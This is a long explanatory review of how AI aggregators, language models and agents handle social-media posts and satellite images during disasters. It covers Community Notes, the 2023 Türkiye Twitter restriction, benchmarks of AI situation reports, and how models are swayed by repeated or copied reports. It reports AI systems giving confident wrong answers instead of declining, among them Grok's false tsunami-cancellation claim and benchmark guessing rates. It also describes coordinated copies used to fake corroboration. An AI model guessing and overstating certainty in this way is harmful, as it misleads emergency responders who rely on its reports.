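AI writers help more with the shortage of notes than with the shortage of raters. A note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, so X's program skips many posts that few people will see. That is sensible for a platform, but a post about one blocked lane may matter to an ambulance crew even if only 40 people read it. AI writers also receive many posts late. Half of the posts in the largest feed open to them were more than three hours old when they entered it, though a tenth entered within nine minutes of being posted.

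An AI-written note also adds less evidence than it seems to if it draws on web pages the aggregator has read too. X's program uses Grok models to search the web and X itself. In July 2025, the Grok chatbot wrongly told users that tsunami alerts had been cancelled.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce notes based on X's open-source program. A false rating from a fact-checker could reduce a post's reach, but a note does not, so a corrected post keeps circulating. By September 2025 Meta was publishing about 6 percent of proposed notes. The Oversight Board advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis, and learned that Meta had no plans for adapting or suspending them during a crisis. In its June 2026 reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta agreed to consider the Board's criteria. It still removes misinformation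 that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

Purohit and colleagues note that X's restriction of free access to its API, through which programs request posts, complicated the work of both researchers and emergency staff. The notes are still free to download, as a comment published by the Oversight Board (2025) points out. But X waits 48 hours to release data on which notes it has shown, according to Miller and colleagues, so an agency relying on the download would learn two days late which posts had been corrected. AI note writers can get live status only for their own notes.

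### Türkiye, February 2023

Governments can also restrict a whole platform. On 8 February 2023, two days after the earthquakes in southern Türkiye, Twitter became largely unusable there for eight to twelve hours. *Turkey*, an analysis by the internet censorship measurement project OONI, shows that on several networks the first step in connecting to Twitter slowed from about a tenth of a second or less to more than three seconds. Connections to Facebook on the same networks stayed normal, which makes earthquake damage an unlikely cause. Vodafone's network instead gave phones a false address for Twitter.

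ARTICLE 19's *Turkey* reports that before Turkey temporarily restricted Twitter, people trapped under earthquake rubble had been using social media to reach rescuers, and rescue teams had been using locations posted on Twitter to organise their work. ARTICLE 19 campaigns for free expression and supported a legal case over the restriction, but KSL's *Anger over Turkey's temporary Twitter block during quake rescue*, a Reuters report, says an unnamed government official admitted that the restriction had temporarily interrupted real calls for help. The official defended it as a response to false claims and to fraudsters collecting money for aid. The restriction began about 60 hours after the first earthquake, within the 72 hours in which rescuers have the best chance of finding people alive. The number of calls it stopped is unknown because messages that people could not send left no record.

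When Turkey's government restricted access to Twitter during the earthquake response, an aggregator watching the site that evening would have seen fewer pleas from the region, which could look as if rescuers were catching up. The remaining posts would have come disproportionately from people with a VPN, which gets around such blocks and can also disguise a user's location. The aggregator could have learned of the restriction from the monitoring group NetBlocks, which reported it that day and warned that it was likely to affect rescue efforts, according to The Record's *Turkey's government restricts access to Twitter amid earthquake response*.

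Milder measures can run into the same difficulty. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) proposes a "crisis mode" in which platforms slow the spread of posts containing hazard keywords in affected regions. This would probably slow some hoaxes, but it could also slow calls for help, since people under a building also use words like "trapped" and "collapsed". Platforms would need to exempt calls for help, and hoaxers would quickly learn to imitate them.

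### Missing notes and missing posts

A post may have no note because nobody proposed one, too few people rated it, or the two sides disagreed. An aggregator might mistake the missing note for a sign that the post has passed a check. The Oversight Board also cites research in which a hostile minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep a helpful note hidden.

Suppose that 30 percent of posts like the one about the dam are false, that a quarter of false posts eventually receive a note, and that true posts never do. Once all the notes have appeared, a post without one has a 24 percent chance of being false. If only 13.5 percent of those notes appear within the first 5.75 hours, the chance at that point is still 29 percent, so the lack of a note provides almost no evidence when a commander most needs it.

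A note that does appear deserves more weight than the absence of one, but somebody still has to read it to see which claim it addresses. A note may be right that a photograph is old without refuting the plea for help posted with it. It can also go out of date, because its status locks after two weeks and conditions can change within minutes, for example when a bridge closes.

A missing post does not show that its claim was false. Platforms also remove posts for other reasons, such as graphic images or a suspended account, and authors delete their own posts. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that a note roughly doubles the odds of deletion, so a post that disappears soon after a note is somewhat more likely to have been false. But a family trapped by a flood may also delete a post giving its address because a boat has come, and an aggregator that recorded the claim as refuted would be wrong.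 Unless somebody knows why a post disappeared, the entry should read "no longer available, reason unknown", with the time at which the system last saw it.

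## Tests of AI-written situation reports and damage assessments

An AI aggregator that receives many posts can still write a report that lacks information responders need. Researchers have tested this by comparing AI drafts with aid organisations' published reports on the same disasters. Others have asked AI systems to assess damage from satellite images.

### AI drafts and professional reports

Kumar compared 121 professional reports with 261 AI drafts on five disasters: Hurricanes Irma and Maria and the Puebla earthquake in 2017, the Kerala floods in 2018, and Cyclone Idai in 2019. Two DeepSeek models, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, wrote the drafts. For each day of a disaster, the model read up to 400 English tweets. Some drafts came from a general prompt and others from one that listed the topics to cover.

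Kumar based the list of topics on 56 professional reports about Idai. V4 Pro listed the kinds of information in each report, and Kumar reduced these to 15 topics, including casualties, displacement, food, access, funding, and the report's date and issuer. Another AI model marked each topic as present (1 point), partly present (0.5) or absent (0). A report's completeness score is the average of these marks, so a report that covers 11 topics fully, covers two partly and omits two scores 12/15, or 0.80.

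On Idai, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the best group of drafts an average score of 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. That difference is far too small to show that the drafts were better, since its 95 percent interval runs from a lead of 0.049 for the professionals to a lead of 0.059 for the drafts. The three other AI judges all ranked the professionals above every group of drafts.

The comparison probably also favours the drafts. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and more than half of the professional reports on Idai, Irma and Maria were longer. When Gemini read 12 of these longer reports in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056, about nine times the drafts' lead. The best drafts also came from the prompt that listed the 15 topics the judges looked for.

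Still, the drafts covered the expected topics about as well as professional reports did. The completeness score does not measure whether the drafts kept the uncertainty in their sources, because none of the 15 topics concerns hedging. A draft that turned "perhaps 40 dead" into "40 dead" would lose no points. V4 Pro's output did mention that professional reports hedge unconfirmed figures, but it described this in several different ways, none common enough to make the list.

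### Figures that were missing from the posts

The drafts did much worse on numbers. They reproduced 11 percent of the figures in same-day official reports on Idai, 5.4 percent on Irma and 8.9 percent on Maria. For deaths, injuries and missing people, the shares were higher, at 33, 52 and 12.5 percent. The last two shares come from only eight and 12 pairs of reports.

Most of the official figures were not in the tweets. Kumar used a program to search each day's tweets for the figures, and it found between 14 and 20 percent of them. Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand, and in 21 of them the number in the tweet referred to something else. The program also missed five of 50 figures that it had marked as absent. Correcting for both kinds of error suggests that the tweets contained roughly one in nine of the official figures, but this estimate is very uncertain because the samples were small.

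A better model could not have recovered the rest from the same tweets. If a survey team counts 1,340 destroyed houses in a district and nobody tweets the number, even a model that reads the tweets perfectly can only leave the number out or invent one. The aggregator needs access to the survey to report it.

More tweets might have helped a little, since HumAID, the collection Kumar used, is a small selection from a much larger set, and some of the missing figures may have been in the rest. But many official figures come from assessments that only an agency can carry out. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that works from humanitarian documents instead of posts and cites them in its answers. Such a system can find official figures, but it has to wait for the documents and will repeat their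 mistakes.

The drafts seem to have invented few numbers. Between 85 and 90 percent of their figures matched a number in that day's tweets, and Kumar checked 25 of the matches by hand and found 24 genuine. This is good evidence that the drafts were faithful to their sources, but it doesn't show that the sources were right. If forty tweets repeat a false death toll, a draft can repeat it too, and anyone who traces the number will find that all forty seem to support it.

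About 15 percent of the drafts' figures appeared in the official reports from the same day. Kumar calls the rest unverified rather than false, because a resident may report a collapse before an agency has counted it. Official counts can also be wrong, so a figure that matches them may still be inaccurate.

The drafts also gave less information about their own origin than the professionals' reports did. Two to four AI judges scored this for each disaster, and the professionals did better in all 12 comparisons, by 0.20 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Software could easily close part of this gap by automatically adding the time of writing and the period the posts cover, but it cannot add the authority of an office that has checked the numbers and takes responsibility for them.

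Other gaps varied by disaster. On displacement, one judge rated the drafts much weaker than professional reports after Idai but slightly stronger after Irma. An agency that tested a tool on only one cyclone could easily misjudge how well it would work on the next.

Kumar was the only person who checked the AI judges, and had also approved the list of topics. Kumar agreed with Gemini on 91 percent of the 100 items checked, all of which came from Idai. All the drafts came from one family of models, and no responders used the drafts. A draft could be ready hours before the first official report, which may be the main advantage of using AI, but the study did not measure this.

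Using only English tweets is another serious limit. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) translated 100 emergency scenarios into 29 languages and had people and a model rate the urgency of each. People's ratings were consistent across languages, while Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, rated one scenario anywhere from "Not Urgent" to "Critical", depending on the language. Some of that variation may come from translation errors, and larger models may do better. But an aggregator that ranked pleas for help this way could put the same family first or last depending on the language they wrote in.

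### Why text-similarity scores mislead

Checking drafts by hand takes time, so researchers often use programs that measure how closely a draft resembles a reference report. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n).

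Suppose the reference reads "The canal bridge is closed and 12 people are missing". A draft that reads "The canal bridge is open and 12 people are missing" could send an ambulance onto a closed bridge, but it shares nine of its ten words with the reference and scores 0.90. A draft that reads "Twelve missing, canal bridge shut" is correct, but the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference is "canal bridge", so it scores 0.27.

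BERTScore, a newer measure, compares words by the contexts in which they usually occur, so it can treat "shut" and "closed" as near-synonyms. But "open" and "closed" also occur in similar contexts, so reversing a fact may lower the score very little.

Kumar found no reliable relation between ROUGE-L and completeness on Idai, Irma or Maria. BERTScore tended to be lower for the more complete drafts, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.47. This is partly because longer drafts covered more topics but were less similar to the references. Kumar also asked an AI model to rate each draft's general quality from 1 to 10, and those ratings rose with completeness on Idai but fell with it on Irma and Maria. These results don't prove that BERTScore is the worse measure, because the completeness score also comes from an AI judge and one researcher's list of topics.

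CrisisFACTS, a research competition that ran in 2022 and 2023, also used human assessors. Its predecessor used only tweets and did not measure repetition (McCreadie and Buntain, *CrisisFACTS*). In the 2023 edition, 11 teams received material from Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and news sites, and their systems had to list the important facts for each day of a disaster (Buntain, Horne and colleagues, 2023, *CrisisFACTS 2023*). Six assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology then labelled the facts, counting a fact as useful if it would help someone fill in the standard American incident status form.

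Of the assessors' 20,606 labels, about 48 percent were "useful", 22 percent "poor" (for example, because a fact was confusing or lacked an important detail), 16 percent "redundant" and 15 percent out of date. The assessors had no label for "false", so they could label a new and clearly worded rumor "useful".

The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, covered only about 18 percent of the facts the assessors accepted. Buntain and colleagues suspect that their software failed to merge similar facts, which would lower every system's score. The assessors also saw only each system's top 32 items for a day, and some days had hundreds of useful facts. A fact that every system missed did not count against any of them. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the systems than for judging how much of a disaster each one captured.

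BERTScore did better here than in Kumar's study, putting about 80 percent of the pairs of systems in the same order as the assessors did. A likely reason is that the competition included simple keyword programs as well as language models, and even a crude measure can separate a very weak system from a strong one. Kumar compared drafts from two closely related models, where the differences were smaller. An agency choosing between two good products is making a comparison more like Kumar's.

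CrisisFACTS ended after 2023 because no experienced team was available to run it. According to Kumar, the 2026 LT4CPR competition on situation reports ranks systems by the average of two similarity measures, BERTScore and BLEURT. Kumar did not test BLEURT. The competition's guidelines also call for comparing the confidence labels in each report with those in the reference, but the official scoring program does not do this, so marking doubtful claims correctly did not improve a team's ranking.

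### Sorting earthquake posts by plausibility

Douglas and colleagues tried to preserve uncertainty in the report. They had Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, rate how well each post fitted an official estimate of the earthquake's impact and give a confidence level for each rating. The model rated each post three times, and the researchers averaged the results. They describe a collection of more than 200,000 posts, but the counts in their results add up to 28,681.

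The researchers then split the posts into four groups, using cutoffs of 3 out of 5 for plausibility and 50 out of 100 for confidence, and had the model write a separate report on each group.

| Claim fits the estimate | Model's confidence in that rating | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Well | High | First internal briefings |
| Well | Low | Monitoring or a targeted check |
| Poorly | High | Possible rumor, or real damage that the estimate missed |
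| Poorly | Low | Low priority |

A high confidence score means that the model's assessment of how well a claim fits the estimate is fairly certain, not that the event is likely to have happened. Readers could easily misunderstand this, and Douglas and colleagues sometimes blur the score's meaning themselves, for instance when they describe the third group as claims that people expressed confidently.

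The researchers tested whether the scores varied between posts and whether the four reports differed from one another. Both did, but this is weak evidence that the method works. Variation was measured on a scale from 0, if every post gets the same score, to 2.32, if all five scores are equally common. It ranged from 0.89 to 1.82 across the six earthquakes, but scores assigned at random would have shown variation close to the maximum. Nobody compared the ratings with what had happened on the ground, so it is unknown whether posts in the first group were true more often than posts in the third.

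Douglas and colleagues give an example of a true report that could seem implausible. In March 2025, an earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise building in distant Bangkok, where there was little other damage. They point out that a system relying on regional estimates might at first rate this collapse as implausible. It could then group reports of the collapse with rumors when rescuers needed them.

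Filtering posts one at a time makes this problem worse. In the earlier bridge example, one witness raised the probability of a collapse only from 5 to 17 percent, but five independent witnesses raised it to 98 percent. A filter that discarded each witness's post as implausible would leave no reports to combine. Grouping the posts about one claim first and counting the independent witnesses would be safer.

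The model also gave many of its ratings the maximum confidence of 100. It would be well calibrated at 90 percent confidence if about 90 in 100 of the ratings it gave at that level were right. Douglas and colleagues could not test this because they had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, though they cite earlier research in which language models overstated their confidence. If a dispatcher sees "100" next to most claims, the number does not help in choosing which one to check.

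### Damage assessment from satellite images

Satellite images can provide evidence that does not depend on what people post. To answer a question such as "How many houses has the flood reached?", an AI agent (a language model that chooses and runs tools itself) has to find an image taken after the flood, outline the water, lay a map of buildings over it and count the houses inside the outline.

*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve sets of tests for agents that work with satellite images and maps. The one most relevant to emergencies is DORA, which has 515 tasks from 45 disasters. The best of the 13 agents tested, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got 53.7 percent right. An expert's sequence of steps, run with the same image tools, got only 80.5 percent right, so some of the errors came from the tools.

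The agents did worse on longer tasks. On tasks with two or three steps, the best agent was seven percentage points behind the expert's sequence, but on those with 11 or more it was 56 points behind. Telling three of the agents which tools to use and in what order improved their answers by only one to four points. A more common problem, accounting for 38.5 percent of the failures, was giving a tool the wrong result from an earlier step. In the flood example, the agent might count the houses along the river's normal course instead of those inside the flooded area.

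The leading agent also did worse with radar. It got 59 percent right on tasks that needed only ordinary optical images, but 34 percent on tasks that also needed radar data. Radar works through cloud, so it may provide the only usable image just after a hurricane.

An agent's message that it has completed an analysis is weak evidence that the resulting map is correct. In one set of 120 questions about the earthquakes in Türkiye, every system running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini completed all the tasks, but the share of correct tool calls ranged from 58 to 96 percent.

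These accuracy figures are already dated. Many of the twelve tests used models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Even DORA, which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not include the leading models of late 2026. Newer models probably do better, but the tests' weaknesses would remain. Only one of the twelve repeats its runs, only three include questions that the agent cannot answer from the data, and none measures calibration.

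Repeating runs matters because an agent may give a different answer the next time. If an agent maps the same flood correctly in eight of ten runs, the chance that five of those ten runs picked at random are all correct is only 22 percent. Repetition also shows which differences between agents are real. DORA's six best agents are within 2.6 points of one another, while in the one test with repeated runs, each model's results varied by 2.4 points on average.

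All of these scores come from prepared tasks. Angelidis and colleagues report that nobody has published a study that replays a past emergency through such an agent or runs one silently alongside analysts during a live emergency. They propose starting with archived emergencies, for which the maps analysts delivered still exist. Until someone does this, it will be hard to know how well an agent would assess damage on the first day after a hurricane, when images may be cloudy or not yet available.

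### Declining to answer

Sometimes the right answer is that nobody can tell yet how bad the damage is. The area may be under cloud, the satellite may not have passed over since the storm, or the image may be too coarse to show a roof. If an agent uses last month's image instead, it will report the houses as intact. If it abstains and says it has no usable image from after the storm, a commander could send a drone.

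More accurate models are not necessarily better at declining tasks they cannot solve. GeoBenchX, one of the test sets that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, has 123 tasks that the agent can solve and 79 that it cannot. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but rejected only 17 percent of the unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90 percent of the unsolvable tasks but also about 23 percent of the solvable ones. An agency needs to know both rates, because a system could avoid every wrong map by declining all tasks, including those it could solve.

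Letting an agent try again can produce more answers without making them more reliable. In a test of 408 yes-or-no questions about satellite data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first answered 40 percent correctly and 16 percent wrongly, and gave no valid answer to the rest. After two more rounds, in which it reviewed its failures and tried again, it answered 64.5 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly. The share of its valid answers that were correct went from 72 to 71 percent, while GPT-5's stayed at 73 percent. With the retries, a user would have received about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions, where previously they would have seen that an answer was missing.

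A test's scoring can encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing, guessing can only help. Nine of the twelve test sets give no credit for declining. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If a wrong map would do five times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the agent should answer only when its probability of being right is above 5/6 (83 percent). This is the same calculation as for the action threshold, and an agent can use it only if its stated probabilities are well calibrated.

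*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a general test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The researchers' firm, Artificial Analysis, also reports how often, when a model fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In late 2025, this rate was 48 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 88 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

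Suppose two models each know the answers to half of 100 questions. The first answers 48 percent of the other 50 incorrectly, so it gives 24 wrong answers and declines 26 times. The second answers 88 percent of them incorrectly, so it gives 44 wrong answers, almost half of its total answers. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell which ones are guesses.

Both companies have since released newer models, whose rates may be very different. An agency that updates the model behind its aggregator should therefore test abstention again on the kind of material it handles. AA-Omniscience tests what models know, so a low rate on it doesn't show that a model will abstain when given 300 posts about an embankment, none from anyone who has seen it.

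## Tests of how language models weigh conflicting and repeated sources

When posts about an emergency disagree, an aggregator has to choose one version, report both or abstain. Researchers study this choice by giving a language model contradictory documents and changing one thing at a time. Suppose one post says the Jatlaan canal embankment has broken and another says it is intact. A researcher could ask the model about the embankment with neither post labelled, then attribute one post to the irrigation ministry, then include the other twice. Any shift in the answer comes from the label or the repetition, because nothing else has changed. Many of these tests use invented facts so that the model can't answer from memory.

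### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models that anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables by altering one detail at a time about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. In one pair, the tables give different dates of birth for a woman named Sarah Kim, and the model has to pick one. The sources were also fictional and included government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media accounts.

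The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added source labels. For example, if a model gives one date a 50 percent chance without labels and 60 percent with them, the effect is 10 percentage points. Many models tend to pick a table based on whether it comes first or second, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, they ranked governments first, newspapers second, and people and social media accounts last. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above people and social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Neither table's date of birth was correct, so these results show only preferences, not accuracy.

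Asking a model which source is more credible imperfectly predicts which one it will favor when the sources conflict. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the reverse of the one in the conflict test.

### What repetition does

Schuster and colleagues then set a government source against social media and gave the social media version extra support in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift in preference |
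|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |

In the first and third cases, every model switched to the social media version. Most of the effect came from seeing the same text twice, and naming a second account added little. The second account should have had more effect than the repetition, because only a second account could belong to another witness.

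Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of the sources. Training worked better. The researchers recorded how Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered when nothing was repeated, then trained a copy to give the same answers when one table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source faced a table with no source. It also reduced the preference for the government source from 29.6 points to 21.5. They tried the method only on this model. Because the method preserves the model's existing ranking, a model that undervalues eyewitnesses before the training will probably still do so afterwards.

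Repetition also affects models' answers when the sources are real web pages. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 15,058 documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models received documents that opposed their initial answer. The models changed their answer on 63 to 68 percent of questions when the documents were all different, and on 70 to 77 percent when they were rewordings of a single document.

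This comparison may overstate the effect. The documents had no source or date, so the models could judge them only by their text. An AI model wrote the rewordings, which may have been clearer than the original pages. With only one or two documents, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different documents than to rewordings, but this reversed as the number of documents grew.

The models changed their answers less often when the context began with one document supporting each answer, and for Llama 3.1 70B, different documents regained their advantage. This is a good reason for an aggregator to search for denials as well as further confirming reports.

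Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its answer most if removed. The model identified the correct document on only 26 percent of questions, so a model's explanation for relying on a report is weak evidence of what influenced its answer.

### Telling a model that reports are copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles and found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9 percent of them. Most of the copying came through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The researchers then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

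| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, as expected, since they had no way to tell the two apart. The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, accepted claims far more often with three copies of a report than with one report, and the note about copying made no clear difference. The note affected Gemini 2.5 Pro too strongly. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, and without the note Gemini accepted 64 percent of claims with one report. With the note it rejected every claim, including the true ones. An aggregator that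 attached such notes to copied posts could therefore drop a genuine warning that many people had shared.

Newer models can do much better when they are told exactly how the reports are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, October 2026) tested models on a problem with an exact solution. Two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report has a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly the errors within a source were related. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.70 and 1.27 at two levels in between, and one if the reports were copies.

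Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched those two intermediate values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three pure copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior and gave three partly dependent reports less weight than one. The researchers let the first two models reason briefly and switched reasoning off for the others, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

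They also tested a common remedy, an instruction to count each source only once. Opus and Sol followed it even when the reports were independent, and their answers went from almost exact to typically about 21 percentage points off. If five residents of one street each reported seeing a collapsed bridge and an aggregator grouped them as a single source, a model following this instruction would discard four real sightings.

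In this test, the prompt specified which reports shared a source. In an emergency, finding that out takes most of the effort, and a model may fail to use the information even when it is available. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that check medical claims against published papers, some of which came from the same clinical trial. The models gave papers from the same trial too much credit even when they recognised the connection.

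### Recognising why sources disagree

If one person posts at ten that a bridge is open and another posts at noon that it is closed, both posts may be true, and a summary should use the newer one. If two people standing at the bridge at noon disagree, someone needs to check the bridge. A model that treats the second case like the first will pick the newest post and leave out the disagreement.

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models identify the type of conflict, if any, among search results. Experts labelled the web search results for 458 questions as showing no conflict (161 questions), answers that complement each other (115), conflicting opinions or research (115), outdated information (62) or misinformation (5). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right label 65 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for always answering "no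 conflict".

The researchers also checked whether each answer suited the type of conflict. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a suitable answer when it could reason first.

| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Prompt gives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36% | 73% | 88% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74% | 76% | 80% |

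Naming the type of conflict in the prompt helped a great deal with real disagreements, which the model otherwise tended to present from one side, but much less with outdated information. Even when the prompt gave the correct type, about one answer in five was unsuitable, often because the model hedged or offered several possible answers when one was correct. The test included only five cases of misinformation, so it provides almost no evidence about how models handle false reports.

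Training can make models better at deciding whether to answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to assess each document, name the conflict, and then answer or refuse. On 736 new examples, the F1 score for refusing correctly rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83. But the labels for source quality in the training data were based on web addresses, so they can't distinguish an eyewitness from a hoaxer on the same social media site.

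### Calculating with disagreement

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes another approach, which calculates how far the sources disagree before the model writes anything. A small model reads each retrieved passage and scores how strongly it supports each candidate answer, counting different phrasings of the same answer together. The system then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and leaves part of each passage's weight unassigned to represent ignorance.

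Suppose post A says that a bridge is closed, post B says that it is open, and each answer has a score of 6. The formula divides each score by 6 + 2, where 2 is the number of candidate answers. It therefore assigns 0.75 to "closed" for post A and 0.75 to "open" for post B, leaving 0.25 unassigned for each post.

To combine the posts, the system multiplies their shares:

- The two claims contradict each other: 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625
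- One post's claim meets the other's unassigned share: 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for each answer
- Both shares are unassigned: 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

EvidentialRAG moves 60 percent of the contradiction into uncertainty, raising uncertainty to 0.0625 + 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.40. The two answers share the remaining 0.60 equally. A standard rule would discard the contradiction and rescale the rest, which can make the result look far too certain. EvidentialRAG answers directly if uncertainty is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is higher. Here it would report that the posts disagree.

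Now suppose that someone copies post A. The system adds passages one at a time, and the same formulas give these results:

| Order of the posts | Uncertainty | "Closed" | "Open" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Posts disagree |
| A, B, copy of A | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 | Bridge is closed |
| A, copy of A, B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 | Posts disagree |

When two posts about a bridge conflict, adding a copy of one is enough to make the summary state that post's claim as fact instead of reporting the dispute, even though nobody else has looked at the bridge. The summary also changes if the dissenting post comes last of the three.

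The method still did better than its competitors. On questions with deliberately unreliable or contradictory search results, 34.8 percent of its answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3 percent for the best alternative. It handled disagreement properly in 51 percent of cases, up from 35 percent. But it counts agreeing passages as separate support and, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, treats all passages as equally reliable.

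Other methods are meant to account for dependence between reports. *LEAP* (2026) groups evidence from a common source before combining it, and *Split the Labor* (2026) gives less weight to additional reports within a group. If either were applied correctly to the example, the copy of post A would have little effect. Both still require a way to identify which posts share a source.

### Imitated corroboration

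Coordinated accounts and planted web pages can make one false claim look as if several sources support it. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests AI research agents for a related failure, in which a chain of people repeating one another passes for independent first-hand evidence. It distinguishes hearsay from testimony, which comes from a source that established the fact itself. "A firefighter told me" could be either, because the firefighter may have heard it from somebody else.

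Metales and colleagues simulated a system that learns from a stream of reports, including false claims that each came with ten copies. When the system required three reports of a claim, it accepted every copied false claim but only a quarter of the true claims, many of which had a single source. When it required two reports that software had not linked as copies, it still accepted 57 percent of the copied false claims. The software missed 8 percent of lightly edited copies, and each missed copy counted as a new source, so the chance of missing at least one copy in ten was 57 percent.

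Showing a model only one report from each group of copies worked better. Models accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies, and at most about 4 points fewer of the true claims. An aggregator could easily do this, as long as it kept the other posts for anyone who wanted to trace them.

The software recognised copies by their shared wording, so it missed every copy that an AI model had reworded. A second test, which compared names, numbers and other details, caught 91 percent of one model's rewordings. It caught only 17 percent of ordinary news articles that drew on a common source, because journalists usually add their own details. Neither test can detect people who agree on a lie and write separate accounts of it, and the researchers call that problem unsolved.

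A false claim about where a report came from can also give the report more weight with a model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changed how much a message influenced models, even when nothing confirmed that the source had sent it. A post that quotes the fire department should therefore count as anonymous until somebody finds the statement on the department's own channels. The same study found that models more readily adopted an error that matched an answer they were already likely to give. After an earthquake, a false report of a collapsed bridge would probably be such an error.

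### From encyclopedic questions to emergencies

Repetition influenced models in tests with invented tables, real web pages and short news reports, so it very likely influences them in emergencies too. The size of the effect could be quite different, partly because the correct answer can change within an hour during an emergency such as a flood. Even encyclopedic answers go out of date. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) checked 1,000 questions from each of five standard tests and corrected between 67 and 240 answers per test, mostly because the facts had changed.

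*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes a recent test that includes the passage of time. A model learns that a binder was in a cupboard at 10:00, receives reports at 13:00 about where it was at 12:00, and has to judge where it is at 14:00. The test separately varies the source's past accuracy, the quality of the new evidence and whether reports share an origin. This is much closer to an emergency, although the situation is an everyday one. According to Shao and colleagues, the test shows that models can recognise signs of reliability without using them.

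Ranking sources is harder, because preferring a government agency to an unknown account is usually sensible but sometimes wrong. During the 2010 Chilean tsunami, the authorities at first ignored correct reports from residents. A model with that preference might have favored the authorities' account. Its bias toward repetition could then have helped by accident, because so many residents were posting the same thing. Training that bias away without teaching the model to count separate witnesses might make it more likely to favor a mistaken official.

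Most studies that use crisis data have not measured how models weigh conflicting or repeated sources. Douglas and colleagues had their model score earthquake posts one at a time, so their results can't show how it responds to several copies together. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* combined findings about cash assistance from English-language reports on ReliefWeb. Its scores measure how far the reports agree, but not whether they are independent. A more direct test would give a model the posts from a past emergency whose outcome is known, add copies of one mistaken post, and record how many copies it takes to change the summary.

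## Cases from live emergencies

Researchers running a laboratory test know the right answer before the model replies, but after a real emergency someone has to work out from bulletins, timestamps and screenshots what was true at each moment and who could have known it. Five emergencies since 2018 left enough of a record to attempt this, though AI caused only some of the errors in them.

### A false cancellation in Hawaii, July 2025

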